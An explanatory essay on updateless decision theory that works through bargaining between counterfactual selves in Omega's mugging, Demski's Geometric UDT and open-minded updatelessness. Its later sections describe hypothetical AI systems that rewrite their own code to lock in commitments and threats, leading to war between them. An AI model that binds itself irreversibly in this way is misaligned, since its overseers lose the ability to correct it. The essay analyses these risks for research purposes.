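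Gamblers know this amount as the Kelly bet, after the engineer John Kelly. The Kelly rule tells you to stake whatever share of your wealth maximises the expected logarithm of your wealth. For a bet that you win with probability p, and that pays b dollars for every dollar staked, the share is

p − (1 − p)/b = 0.5 − 0.5/100 = 0.495.

In a Nash bargain, each party's weight is one over its gain. With a disagreement point of $0, the gains are $25,250 for heads and $252.50 for tails, so the self who sees tails counts 100 times as much as the self who sees heads. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are 1/101 for heads and 100/101 for tails. By these weights, paying $1 after tails exactly offsets receiving $100 after heads, so the agent has no reason to pay more or less. The agent still believes that the coin was fair; the weights only measure how much each branch counts in the agreement. They shift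 as the agent pays. They are equal before the first $100 payment, but the self who sees tails counts about 26 times as much after one payment, about 68 times after two, and more than 150 times after three.

The $500 matters a great deal. An agent with $5,000 and no income would pay Omega for 25 weeks. If each self instead has a weekly income and values its total income over time, the agent gives up at most 49.5% of that income, so anyone who earns more than about $202 a week would pay the full $100 every week, forever. In the original story you can comfortably afford the payments, so under the bargain you may well never stop paying. The bargain limits the share of your resources that goes to a counterfactual self, however many weeks the payments continue.

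A single agent with logarithmic utility would choose the same amounts in all these cases. The bargain makes a difference here only because each self's utility is linear in money. *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority* (Garrabrant, 2022) also considers bargaining between selves whose utility is already roughly logarithmic. If each self's utility is the logarithm of its wealth plus one dollar, the agent with $500 pays about $182. Garrabrant is unsure whether anyone should be that cautious.

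### Who owns the $500

Garrabrant's post is mainly about ordinary bets, but it also gives a reason for starting the bargain from no money. Suppose you have $100 and can bet at even odds on either side of a coin that you know has a 60% chance of landing heads. To maximise your expected wealth, you should bet all $100 on heads, which leaves the self who sees tails with nothing. Garrabrant suggests that we could instead treat that self as the rightful owner of 40% of the money. The self who sees heads would then bet $60 on heads, and the self who sees tails would bet $40 on tails. The $40 on tails cancels $40 of the bet on heads, leaving a net bet of $20 on heads, as the Kelly rule recommends.

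If the bookmaker takes a cut, betting on both sides wastes money. Garrabrant then has the selves bargain over how to share the money saved by not doing this, with having no money as the zero point, and the result is still the Kelly bet. The usual argument for the Kelly rule is that, over a long enough series of bets, someone who follows it will almost certainly end up richer than someone who doesn't. Garrabrant's argument applies even to a single bet, so it could apply to a coin that Omega tosses only once.

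The same idea of ownership explains why the agent with $500 pays just under half. Each self owns $250. The self who sees heads commits its whole share to Omega. The self who sees tails keeps its share in cash, but it has no use for that cash if the coin lands heads, so it sells its claim to the money in that case. At Omega's odds, $250 after heads is worth $2.50 after tails. The agent therefore pays Omega $250 minus $2.50, or $247.50.

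So a disagreement point of $0 amounts to giving each self half of everything the agent has, whichever way the coin lands. Someone who has seen tails and has $500 in the bank would find that hard to accept. They could reply that all of the money is theirs and that they will keep it if there is no agreement.

If refusal is the disagreement point, each self has $500 without an agreement, and again the self who sees tails vetoes every payment. Demski admits that bargaining is hard to apply directly to a counterfactual mugging, because "the mugged branch simply loses out (if it pays up)" and the other branch has nothing to offer it.

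Between these two assumptions, any answer from nothing to $247.50 is possible.

| What each self has without an agreement | What the agent pays after tails |
|---|---|
| $0 | $247.50 |
| $250 | $123.75 |
| $400 | $49.50 |
| $500 | nothing |

Nearly all of the difference comes from the self who sees tails. A $100 rise in only that self's fallback lowers the payment by $50, while the same rise in only the other self's fallback increases it by 50 cents.

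A commenter on Garrabrant's post suggested another starting point, in which each possible self controls a share of the money proportional to its probability. In Omega's game, the self who sees heads could then give its $250 to Omega without asking anyone. Only the other self's unused cash would be left to bargain over. The agent would pay $248.75, slightly more than the Kelly bet.

If refusal were always the disagreement point, nobody would buy fire insurance, because the self whose house is safe would veto the premium. A defender of the veto can reply, as with the losing bet on a horse, that people agree to insurance in advance. But then the timing justifies refusing Omega, as it does for any updateful agent, and the bargain adds nothing to that justification.

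Demski asks us to imagine, vaguely, that paying Omega is one part of a larger agreement. For example, suppose that a second predictor will give the agent $300 after tails if the agent would have paid $100 after heads. Now each self can do something for the other. If both selves have $500 without an agreement, and the agent pays Omega x after tails, the product of their gains is

(100x − 100)(300 − x).

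It is largest when x is $150.50. The self who sees tails gives up about half of the $300 that the other self's cooperation brings it. Even if Omega offered a million dollars for every $100, the agent would still pay only about $150, because the self who sees heads can do only so much in return. Demski's 2024 essay does not describe such a larger agreement, and a year later, in *Geometric UDT*, Demski called the essay mostly motivation without a concrete proposal.

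### One coin or five

A reader thought that Omega's weekly visits were the same as a single visit at which it asks for a recurring payment. That is true if Omega uses the same toss every week. If it tosses a new coin for each visit, a bargain between the possible selves gives a very different result.

Suppose an agent starts with $600, Omega visits it five times, and it always pays after tails. If a single toss covers all five visits, the agent ends with $50,600 after heads and $100 after tails. If each visit has its own independent toss, it ends with $100 + $10,100h, where h is the number of heads.

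| An agent with $600 that always pays | One toss for all five visits | A new toss for each visit |
|---|---|---|
| Average final wealth | $25,350 | $25,350 |
| Chance of ending with only $100 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 32 |
| Geometric mean of final wealth | about $2,250 | about $20,080 |

An agent that averages final wealth sees no difference between the two games. By the geometric mean, always paying is almost nine times as good with new tosses as with a single toss. With new tosses, the same self makes at least one payment and gets at least one $10,000 reward in 30 of the 32 possible sequences. With a single toss, half of the possible selves make all the payments and the other half get all the rewards.

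An agent that maximises the geometric mean would pay every time in the game with new tosses. With one toss, it would pay three times and refuse twice, which raises its geometric mean from about $2,250 to about $3,030. Garrabrant compares maximising expected wealth over many bets to putting all your money into one world that becomes less and less likely. This would be fine if that world could send money to the others. In the game with one toss, the self who sees heads can't pay the other self back unless the agent could bet on the coin beforehand.

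One commenter thought it misleading to say that occasional payment resolves the conflict between learning and updatelessness, because each time Omega asks, the agent must either act on what it knows or ignore it. Demski answered that an agent can still benefit some from being updateless without sacrificing too much in any one branch. In the five-visit example, paying twice earns the self who sees heads $20,000 of a possible $50,000 and leaves the self who sees tails with $300, whereas paying all five times would leave that self with nothing.

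## Bargaining between hypotheses in Geometric UDT, 2025 to 2026

In the example with $500 and five visits, the agent pays Omega twice if the bargain starts from both selves having nothing, and never pays if the bargain starts from refusal. *Geometric UDT*, which Demski posted on 6 November 2025, starts the bargain from what each party would get under an agent that updates on evidence as usual, and any agreement must leave each party at least that well off.

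The bargaining parties in this proposal are hypotheses, which may be about a coin, the right prior or what people value. Demski meant the proposal to explicitly model ideas from a 2023 post by Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and SMK, in which they looked for a middle way between updateful and updateless agents. LessWrong's topic page *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski last edited in May 2026, lists three posts on the idea, and Demski's is the newest.

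### Puppies and rainbows

In Demski's main example, an AI has to learn what people value. Its designers have narrowed human values down to two possibilities, puppies and rainbows, and think each is 50% likely. The AI will learn which is right within three seconds of being switched on. A universe full of what people value is worth 100 units of utility if that is rainbows and 90 if it is puppies, because puppies are harder to make. A universe full of the one people don't value is worth nothing.

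An updateful AI looks at the evidence and makes whatever people value. An updateless AI uses its prior to compare four policies. The table gives each policy's average utility in two versions of the example.

| Policy | People care only about their own world | People care equally about both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people value | 95 | 95 |
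| Make what people don't value | 0 | 95 |

In the first version, the best policy is to make whatever people value, so UDT learns from the evidence like any sensible agent. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes when to expect this. UDT acts on what it has observed in one branch if its choice there has almost no effect on how well things go in other branches or how likely those branches are.

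They illustrate this with a mugging in which Omega's coin has an unknown bias and Omega first shows you some practice tosses. If Omega predicts what you would do after seeing the tosses you actually saw, UDT uses those tosses to estimate the chance that Omega will ask for money, and pays only if that chance is low enough. If Omega instead averages over everything you might have seen, UDT ignores the practice tosses and treats the coin as fair.

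In the second version, people who value puppies also want there to be puppies in the world where people value rainbows, and vice versa. Following Diffractor, Demski calls such values "nosy neighbors". There is a 50% chance that people value rainbows. If they do, and the AI always makes rainbows, they get 100 for the rainbows in their own world and another 100 for those in the other. This policy averages 100, while making whatever people value averages 95. UDT therefore makes rainbows everywhere, even after learning that people value puppies.

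Demski argues that a person can care about a world that doesn't exist because one world can contain facts about another. Somebody might simulate the rainbow world in detail, and mathematics already contains a description of it, or a good approximation. A person who cares about patterns in a mathematical model, as well as the instances they can see, has nosy values in this sense.

Even people who care only about their own world can end up in the same position if something in that world depends on what happens in another. Demski imagines Omega creating or destroying puppies in the puppy world based on a simulation of the rainbow world. The counterfactual mugging works this way too.

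### The rule

Geometric UDT chooses a policy in three steps:

1. Divide the prior into hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on.
2. Find the policy π₀ that an updateful agent would follow, and work out its expected utility under each hypothesis. This is the disagreement point.
3. Choose the policy π that maximises the product of the gains,

[E(u | H₁, π) − E(u | H₁, π₀)] × [E(u | H₂, π) − E(u | H₂, π₀)] × …,

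where E(u | H, π) is the expected utility of following π if H is true.

The rule does not specify what kind of updateful agent sets the disagreement point. Suppose the AI's evidence leaves it 80% confident that people value puppies and care only about their own world. An agent that maximises expected utility by those beliefs makes only puppies. Demski's alternative is an agent that uses Thompson sampling: it picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current probability, and acts as if it were true. That agent makes rainbows one time in five, which gives rainbow lovers a better disagreement point.

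In the second version of the example, the updateful policy yields 90 if people value puppies and 100 if they value rainbows. Making puppies everywhere would raise the puppy figure to 180 but lower the rainbow figure to zero, and making rainbows everywhere would do the opposite. No policy improves on both figures, so the AI can keep to the updateful policy of making whatever people value.

As one reader of the post noticed, the product needs a restriction, because a policy that makes things worse under two hypotheses has two negative gains, and their product is positive. In the first version of Demski's example, making what people don't value lowers the two figures from 90 and 100 to zero, which gives a score of (−90) × (−100) = 9,000. Making what they do value scores zero, so the formula would pick the worst policy available. Geometric UDT therefore needs Nash's condition that no party ends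 up below the disagreement point.

The parties can gain from trade when each world is better at making what the other wants. Suppose people are as nosy as before, but the puppy world can produce either 90 units' worth of puppies or 200 of rainbows, and the rainbow world can produce either 100 of rainbows or 180 of puppies. If the AI makes rainbows in the puppy world and puppies in the rainbow world, puppies double from 90 to 180 and rainbows from 100 to 200. This is the Nash solution, and it resembles the trade Nesov described between two agents, only one of whom will ever exist.

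### An honest prior and a fair one

Unlike Garrabrant's geometric rationality, Demski's rule keeps the independence axiom, because the policy it selects always maximises expected utility under some prior. Demski explained why in *Complete Class* (2018), using an example with three actions and two possible worlds. The first action is worth 1 in one world and 10 in the other, the second is worth 10 and 1, and the third is worth 2 in both. No prior makes the third action best, since one of the first two always has an expected value of at least 5.5. An agent has no reason to take the third action even so, because tossing a coin between the first two gives it an expected 5.5 in both worlds.

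A complete class theorem extends this result to any number of options when there are finitely many possible worlds. Each policy is represented by a point whose coordinates are its values under each hypothesis. The points form a convex set because the agent can randomise between policies. If no policy beats a given one under every hypothesis, a line, or a plane in higher dimensions, separates the set from all the points that would be improvements. The slope of that line gives the probabilities under which the policy is best.

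A Nash bargain weights each hypothesis by one over its gain. Scaling these weights to add up to 1 gives what Demski calls the "fair" prior, while the "honest" prior represents what the agent believes. An agent with the honest prior may completely ignore the correct hypothesis about human values, however strong the evidence for it becomes.

The fair prior depends on what the hypotheses can offer each other, so it changes if the agent's options change. Demski's agent can still satisfy the independence axiom because it makes a single choice covering every situation it might face, as in the revised version of UDT.

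### Omega's coin

Demski does not work out what the formula implies for a counterfactual mugging, so the calculations below are new. They show that the answer depends on whether heads and tails belong to the same hypothesis.

Suppose first that they are separate, and that the money matters only to the self who gets it. An updateful agent refuses to pay, so refusal is the disagreement point. Once again, the self who sees tails vetoes every payment, however large the reward.

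If a single hypothesis, "Omega has tossed a fair coin", covers both outcomes, the agent has only one gain to maximise, the average over heads and tails. Paying raises that average by $4,950, so the agent pays. If its utility is linear in money, it pays at any scale, as it would under UDT.

With separate hypotheses, the agent also pays if each self has nosy values and cares as much about money in the other branch as in its own. Paying is then worth $10,000 − $100 = $9,900 to each. cousin_it's $5,050 bet on tails, made beforehand, would have a similar effect because it leaves both selves better off.

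Without nosy values or a bet, an agent facing a one-way mugging therefore pays either everything or nothing. Neither way of dividing the prior supports many people's view of Nesov's case, that paying $100 is reasonable but ruining oneself is not.

### When each self can help the other

A graded answer appears when both branches have something to offer. Suppose Omega tosses one fair coin and makes two requests:

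- After tails, it asks you to pay any amount up to $500. After heads, it gives you 100 times what you would have paid after tails.
- After heads, it asks you to pay any amount up to $100. After tails, it gives you twice what you would have paid after heads.

Let x be the payment after tails and y the payment after heads. If utility is linear in money and heads and tails are separate hypotheses, the product of the gains is

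(100x − y)(2y − x).

For a given y, setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives 200x = 201y, so x = 1.005y. The product grows as x and y increase in this proportion, so the self who sees heads pays the full $100 and the self who sees tails pays $100.50.

An agent that averages over the branches instead maximises ½(99x + y) and pays the maximum in both. In every row below except the first, the self who sees heads pays $100.

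| Payment after tails | Result after heads | Result after tails | Average | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (both refuse) | $0 | $0 | $0 | 0 |
| $50 | +$4,900 | +$150 | $2,525 | 735,000 |
| $100.50 (the bargain) | +$9,950 | +$99.50 | about $5,025 | 990,025 |
| $150 | +$14,900 | +$50 | $7,475 | 745,000 |
| $500 (UDT) | +$49,900 | −$300 | $24,800 | not allowed |

The self who sees tails gives up about half of the $200 it gets from the other self's cooperation. It would never pay more than $200, however much Omega offered after heads. So the payment is limited by how much the self who sees heads can do in return. If that self could pay up to $500 instead of $100, both would pay in full and the bargain would agree with UDT. The rule limits how much the selves trade, and neither loses on balance.

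The agent reaches this result only if it considers both requests together. Demski and colleagues show how considering choices separately can go wrong. Their agent chooses twice between a red and a green button, forgetting its first choice before it makes the second. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. Dai's first version of UDT chose one response at a time, so it would press red if it expected to press red on the other occasion. In Omega's two-way game, as in the symmetric mugging, selves who bargained over one request at a time would each veto their own payment.

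The fair prior in this example gives heads a probability of 1/101 and tails 100/101. Under this prior, every payment from $0 to $500 after tails is equally good, provided the self who sees heads pays $100. A complete class theorem guarantees only that the bargain is among the best policies under the fair prior, so the agent still needs the product to settle on $100.50.

The agent expects about $19,775 less from the bargain than from UDT when it uses its honest prior. This could make the bargain unstable. Demski and colleagues prove that an agent using the revised UDT never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its results depend only on its behavior. A bargaining agent would want to become an ordinary UDT agent if it judged changes to itself by its honest prior. It would not want this if it judged them by the fair prior, but then it would need a reason to keep using that prior.

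### What happens to the stakes

Growth in sense (a), in which every amount rises together, does not change the bargain's terms. If Omega's limits were $500,000 and $100,000, the self who sees tails would pay $100,500, a thousand times as much as before.

Growth in sense (b), where one side has much more at stake, no longer changes the outcome, because a Nash bargain ignores the scale of each party's utilities. If every unit of money mattered a million times more after tails, UDT would have the self who sees tails pay nothing and the self who sees heads pay $100, but the bargained payments would stay at $100.50 and $100. In the puppy example with nosy values, the same change to the puppy hypothesis would switch UDT from rainbows everywhere to puppies everywhere, but would not affect the bargain.

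This protects each party from another with enormous stakes, but it can also ignore real differences in stakes. If the two selves share a utility function, a factor of a million is such a difference. If each dollar would save a life after tails but only buy somebody a coffee after heads, a person who cared about strangers in both branches would not want to ignore that.

Concave utility still changes the terms of the bargain. If the agent owns $1,000 and has logarithmic utility, it pays only about $64 after tails under the bargain, because each additional dollar it gets after heads adds less utility. UDT with the same utility function still pays all $500. Wealth in sense (c) therefore affects the bargain only through the agent's utility function. With linear utility, the $1,000 is part of the disagreement point and cancels out.

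### How to divide the prior

In the formula as given, each hypothesis counts as one party, however unlikely. If Omega's coin had a one in a million chance of landing heads, the self who sees tails would still pay $100.50. Demski expects the disagreement point to partly correct for this, since an updateful agent gives more weight to a hypothesis that becomes more probable. That doesn't help with a coin toss, because the agent learns the result for certain and refuses on either side.

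The number of parties also matters. Dividing tails into "tails and rain" and "tails and no rain" counts the self who sees tails twice and lowers its payment to $67.33, although the weather has nothing to do with the game. Kalai (1977) proved in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining* that copying the parties in this way has the same effect as giving them unequal weights.

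Demski therefore offers a second version, which raises each gain to the power of the hypothesis's probability. If heads has probability p, the payment after tails in the two-way game becomes 1 + 199p dollars.

| Chance of heads | Payment after tails |
|---|---|
| 1% | $2.99 |
| 10% | $20.90 |
| 50% | $100.50 |
| 90% | $180.10 |

Splitting tails into separate hypotheses for different weather no longer changes anything, just as listing a moral theory twice made no difference in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's bargain. Changing the units from dollars to cents multiplies every policy's score by the same number, so the ranking of policies stays the same. This answers a reader's worry that powers would favour unlikely hypotheses when gains are smaller than 1, since whether a gain is smaller than 1 depends on the units.

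Powers don't solve the problem when the two halves of a hypothesis favor different policies. Splitting the hypothesis "Omega has tossed a fair coin" into heads and tails still turns an agent that pays any amount into one that never pays.

In a 2026 essay about what counts as a decision problem, Demski suggests that the agent should divide the possible worlds according to its moral uncertainty, meaning the facts that bear on what it might care about. Someone who cares only about good outcomes in the actual world can treat the result of Omega's coin toss as one of these facts and refuse to pay. If the division has only one part, the result is ordinary UDT.

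This reasoning starts from what makes something a single agent. Demski thinks one agent's decisions should fit together, much as an animal's heart, teeth and habits mostly work towards the same ends, and that good advice should not set those decisions against each other. Two selves who both refuse in the two-way game fail this test, since both could do better. They need not fail it in the original mugging, because a self who cares only about its own branch gains nothing by paying.

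The same essay argues that a designer who judges decision procedures by their average results over a whole problem should favour paying Omega. The two positions are compatible if the designer takes the average within each part of the division. Demski adds that sufficiently fine divisions lead to fully updateful behaviour, but admits that the details are unfinished. Under the 2025 rule, fine divisions do not always have this effect. In the symmetric mugging, the agent pays even if heads and tails are separate hypotheses, because paying leaves both selves $9,900 better off.

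This gives a reason for dividing the prior one way or another, and it agrees with Garrabrant's idea that the purpose of the money matters. But two people who disagree about paying Omega will probably also disagree about whether the coin bears on what they care about.

### Whether to make rainbows everywhere

One reader of Demski's post thought UDT was right to make rainbows everywhere in the second version of the example. The reader argued that if people who value puppies and people who value rainbows each want the same thing in every world, there is no point in finding out which world this is. On this view, the AI should make rainbows because they take fewer resources to make.

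Demski replied that this depends on what the 50% figures mean. If people care equally about each thing, the AI should make rainbows. But if they have definite values and don't yet know them, the AI should try to satisfy those values. Filling the universe with rainbows would be an avoidable catastrophe for people who turned out to love puppies.

The reader asked whether assuming nosy values cancelled this distinction. While replying, Demski saw the point and conceded that the case for an AI that learns our values seemed to depend on those values not being nosy. Demski still held that people can know Geometric UDT is better by their true values, whatever those are.

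That is correct if the alternative is an updateful AI, because the bargain never leaves any hypothesis worse off than the updateful policy does. It is not correct if the alternative is making rainbows everywhere, which would give people who value rainbows 200 instead of 100. The bargain guarantees puppy lovers 90, where UDT would leave them with nothing, but it lowers the average from 100 to 95.

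The last row of the table further supports the reader's argument. With fully nosy values, making what people don't value is worth 90 to puppy lovers and 100 to rainbow lovers, the same as making what they do value, so the product is the same for both policies. Anyone who finds it absurd to make what people don't value probably doesn't believe that human values are this nosy.

Designers could also try to exclude nosy values by giving them a probability of zero or, as another reader proposed, by telling the AI to match whatever values it observes locally instead of making the whole set of possible worlds fit one pattern. Demski rejects assigning zero probability because human values may be nosy. When Demski suggested "nice neighbors" as a name for the opposite kind of values, a reader objected that people with such values wouldn't care if everyone around them was being tortured.

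### Opposed hypotheses

Demski points out a more serious problem with the product. If two hypotheses have exactly opposite values, any gain for one is a loss for the other. Suppose the agent in the two-way game also has two hypotheses about cats, one on which more cats are better and one on which fewer are. Omega's game has no effect on cats, so both cat hypotheses have a gain of zero. The product is then zero for every permitted policy, so the agent is indifferent between refusing every payment and making the payments that would help both selves. A reader asked whether one such pair could spoil the whole bargain, and Demski thought it could.

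Researchers who study how to divide goods fairly face the same zero product, for example when two people want only the same single item. *Maximum Nash Welfare and Other Stories About EFX* (2020) uses a standard remedy, which is to make the number of people who get something of value as large as possible, then maximise the product for those people alone. This would work for the cats, because the agent would find a policy under which both heads and tails gain, leave the cat hypotheses out of the product, and pay $100.50 after tails.

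But in fair division nobody can end up with less than nothing, while a self who pays Omega can. In the original mugging, one self gains if the agent pays and neither gains if it refuses, so the remedy, taken literally, would have the agent pay as much as it could after tails, even if Omega offered only a cent for every thousand dollars paid. The remedy therefore needs the rule that nobody may fall below the disagreement point.

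That rule gives every hypothesis a veto, however unlikely it is. In Demski's Lizard World, the lizards reward anyone who follows the policy of an updateful agent. Suppose Earth is one hypothesis, covering both sides of Omega's coin, and Lizard World is another. A small reward in a very improbable world would not stop a UDT agent from paying Omega, but it would stop an agent bound by the bargain. A policy of paying loses the lizards' reward, which puts the lizard hypothesis below its disagreement point. This is true even if the reward is a dollar and Lizard World has a probability of one in a billion. Raising each hypothesis's gain to the power of its probability changes how the hypotheses share gains, but it doesn't remove the veto.

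The veto also protects Earth. If the lizards instead rewarded people for burning down their own houses on Earth, a UDT agent would burn down its house for a large enough reward, but the bargaining agent would not.

With a very broad prior, though, the updateful policy may be the only one that every hypothesis accepts. Demski thinks this will be common with machine learning, where the prior may include the exact opposite of each possible set of values. Demski tentatively suggests requiring agreement only within a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it almost certainly includes actual human values. The agent could then ignore the lizards and any values opposed to whatever people want. The bargain would guarantee nothing to hypotheses outside the coalition, so if heads were inside and tails outside, it would not limit how much the agent paid Omega.

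## Binding commitments by AI systems, 2019 to 2026

A bargain between hypotheses can include only hypotheses the agent has thought of, and an agent that commits early has thought of fewer. People who resolve to follow a policy for life can usually change their minds, but an AI system that can rewrite its own code might make such a resolution permanent, and could have a reason to do so before it has thought very hard.

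### Racing to commit

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if resisting would leave it worse off, and it threatens others if it expects them to give in. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other driver can now only swerve or crash.

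At low stakes, reputation usually prevents this kind of bullying. A child may refuse to give a bully lunch money because giving in would invite more demands. But a threat can be severe enough to outweigh the benefit of a reputation for toughness, just as a large enough payment outweighs the value of staying in a village's insurance arrangement.

The race to commit depends on what each agent knows as well as on timing. An agent that works out a rival's commitment before making its own has to adapt to it, so thinking about the rival can be a disadvantage. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so an agent has a reason to do it while it still knows little.

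In Kokotajlo's main example, two AI systems think for a while about game theory and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish bullies. One counts any demand for more than the Nash solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they end up in all-out war.

They may disagree over only a small share of the total. When Ruth and Sam divided $100, the Nash solution gave Ruth $66.67, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gave Sam $38.20. If each insists on the more favourable figure, their demands total $104.87, so they lose the whole $100 over a difference of $4.87. With $100 billion to divide, they would lose all of it over $4.87 billion.

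Eliezer Yudkowsky answered that only foolish agents get caught this way. Suppose two people have $10 to divide, you think $5 each is fair, and the other person insists on $6. You can agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other person then expects slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5, so they gain nothing by being greedy. If Sam treated Ruth this way, he would accept her demand almost 93% of the time, since $61.80 is about 93% of $66.67.

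This reduces the chance of breakdown from certainty to about 7%, at any scale. Two people might accept that risk if a breakdown would lose them $100, but it would be alarming if a breakdown meant war between powerful AI systems. The method also deters only those who adjust their demands to it. Ruth may have committed before she considered how Sam would respond, and may refuse to reconsider for fear of losing bargaining power. Wei Dai, who had thought about the problem since 2009, was unsure whether it has a good solution even in theory.

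Kokotajlo gives reasons why AI systems may be more prone to disaster than people, though he does not predict disaster by default. AI systems can bind themselves by changing their code, and some may be hard to retaliate against. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, wrote in 2026 that AI systems might also deploy subagents whose instructions others can audit. Two systems could then each agree to cooperate only if the other had made the same commitment. But the ability to make such commitments could also let them lock in incompatible demands.

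### Discovering a possibility too late

In the 2023 LessWrong post that Geometric UDT draws on, Macé, Clifton and Kollin asked what a committed agent should do when it discovers a possibility it had never considered. The agent cannot update its beliefs in the usual way, as it could after learning that an unlikely event had happened, because it had given the new possibility no probability.

A closed-minded updateless agent keeps to its plan even when it discovers a possibility it had not conceived of. An open-minded one asks what prior it should have started with, given everything it can now conceive of. It then follows the best policy under that prior, choosing only among policies consistent with its past actions.

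An open-minded agent still pays Omega after the coin lands tails, because it always knew that could happen. But if it had committed to paying before it thought of No-mega, a rival who rewards people for refusing, it would now estimate how likely No-mega should have seemed at the outset and refuse to pay if that probability was high enough.

Macé and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Chicken in which the other driver moves first and can predict what Alice will do. An ordinary driver swerves if Alice will dare regardless, and dares if she would swerve in response. A crazy driver always dares. The table shows Alice's payoffs from her two main policies, where p is the prior probability that the driver is crazy.

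| If the other driver dares, Alice will | Ordinary driver | Crazy driver | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| dare too | 0 | −10 | −10p |
| swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Daring is better if p, the chance that the driver is crazy, is below 1/10. This threshold depends only on how bad a crash is compared with swerving, so multiplying every figure by a thousand would not change it. But if a crash were a million times as bad as swerving, even a one-in-a-million chance would make swerving as good as daring. When stakes are lopsided, an early commitment can therefore be a mistake because of a possibility that seemed too remote to consider.

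Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy drivers and commits to daring. The other driver then dares, which she had believed impossible, and she realises that the driver may be crazy. If she is closed-minded, she crashes. If she is open-minded and decides that she should have considered ordinary and crazy drivers equally likely, she swerves, because −1 is better than −5.

If she decides instead that the chance should have been 5%, she dares. An ordinary driver would have foreseen this and swerved, so she can now be sure that the other driver is crazy and that she will crash. She dares anyway because, by her revised prior, daring was worth −0.5 and swerving was worth −1. An open-minded agent can correct a bad prior, but it can still follow a reasonable policy that turns out terribly.

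The result depends on her prior, and there is no agreed way to choose one. Under one popular rule, she keeps the relative probabilities of the possibilities she already knew about, but the rule does not determine how much probability the new one should get. Critics of the rule argue that discovering a new possibility can also be evidence about the old ones.

### Exploiting an open mind

Open-mindedness can also leave Alice worse off. If an ordinary driver knows that she would swerve once she thought of crazy drivers, that driver can dare in order to make her think of them. She then gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0 against the same driver.

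Macé and colleagues therefore consider a second kind of open-minded agent, which keeps its old plan whenever revising the plan would let somebody exploit the agent in this way. In Chicken this agent always dares, so ordinary drivers cannot take advantage of it. But if half of all drivers are crazy, it gets −5 on average, while an agent that swerves gets −1. They show that no rule can always avoid exploitation and also always choose the best policy by the revised prior, and they prefer to choose the best policy.

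Even an agent that agrees with them might want to become closed-minded later. Being closed-minded may take less computation, and it may keep the agent from adopting beliefs or preferences it would now reject. Other agents may also find a fixed policy easier to predict, which makes it a more effective threat. An open-minded agent can therefore face the same pressure to commit as the agents in Kokotajlo's race.

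### Learning without losing an advantage

Martín Soto argued in 2024 that this difficulty is a basic feature of mixing learning with strategy. If your actions depend on what you learn, you can respond well to your situation, but other agents can influence you by controlling what you learn. Ignoring what you learn prevents this influence, but you may then act on badly mistaken beliefs.

For instance, suppose two drivers in Chicken each believe there is a 5% chance that the other has already committed to driving straight. If a crash is ten times as bad as giving way, each expects to gain by committing, so both commit and crash. Both maximised expected utility given their priors. With more thought, they might have realised that the other was reasoning the same way, but each committed early to avoid having to respond to the other.

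Yudkowsky replied that updateless agents have no reason to avoid information, because they can learn anything and then respond as their past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said the problem is deciding which information should affect an agent's actions. An agent can't first learn everything and then choose what to use, because that choice would depend on what it had learned. It has to choose using its prior, and agents with different priors may choose policies that clash.

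Others thought that an agent could at least act on the results of its own calculations while staying updateless about what it observes, so that thinking clearly would never be a disadvantage. Soto doubted that every agent would give up the advantages of ignoring a calculation. A defender of open-minded updatelessness argued that this approach already accounts for any specific reason the agent has to expect harm from staying open-minded, and that expecting harm without such a reason would be arbitrary.

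Even superintelligent systems may not solve this problem, because greater intelligence could help agents take a little more for themselves as well as cooperate. Soto compared the problem to beating a copy of yourself at Go, which gets no easier as you improve because the copy improves too.

Soto also compared a firm early commitment to a very risky bet. The agent gains enormously if its prior about everybody else is right and does badly if the prior is wrong. Agents that respond to evidence might survive longer, as gamblers who follow the Kelly rule do, but they might also lose much of what they have to agents that exploit them. Soto did not know which effect would be larger.

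### Sharing power before anyone has won

Waiting can also rule out agreements that are possible only while nobody knows who will benefit. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) examines this problem. Its main example is a deal that the United States and China would make before either has used advanced AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take nearly all future resources.

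Suppose that without a deal the winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each country's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so the winner gets a utility of 4 and the loser gets 0. At even odds, the race has an expected utility of

½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2,

which is the utility of having 10² = 100 units for certain. An equal split would give each country 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

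The whole benefit comes from concave utility. The race gives each side 5,000.5 units on average, so a country whose utility was linear in resources would very slightly prefer to race.

Now let p be the United States' chance of winning. Its expected utility from the race is 4p, and an equal split is worth log₁₀ 5,000, or about 3.70. It accepts the split if

4p ≤ 3.70, or p ≤ 0.925.

China's expected utility from the race is 4(1 − p), so it accepts an equal split if p is at least 0.075. Both sides therefore accept only when each has between about an 8% and a 92% chance of winning.

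The United States and China can still agree on an unequal split when the odds are more lopsided. If the United States has a 99% chance of winning, it will accept no less than about 91% of the resources, while China will accept as little as about 0.01%. The table shows how much is left to divide after each side gets just enough to make the deal as good as racing.

| Favourite's chance of winning | Units left to divide |
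|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 |
| 90% | 6,016 |
| 95% | 3,688 |
| 99% | 879 |

Forethought does not say how the countries should divide the 10,000 units. Under a Nash bargain in which the countries race if they fail to agree, a country with a 90% chance of winning the race would get about 8,850 units. That country would also accept half rather than race, but its chance of winning is high enough for it to demand more.

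The countries should expect the gains to shrink as they learn more. Suppose the odds are even today, and next year one country or the other will have a 90% chance of winning. The amount left to divide will then fall from 9,800 to 6,016, whichever country is ahead. From any starting odds, the amount shrinks on average as the countries learn more, provided both sides agree on the probabilities and update them correctly. The leader may want to hold out for better terms, but the other side can offer it a larger share to settle now.

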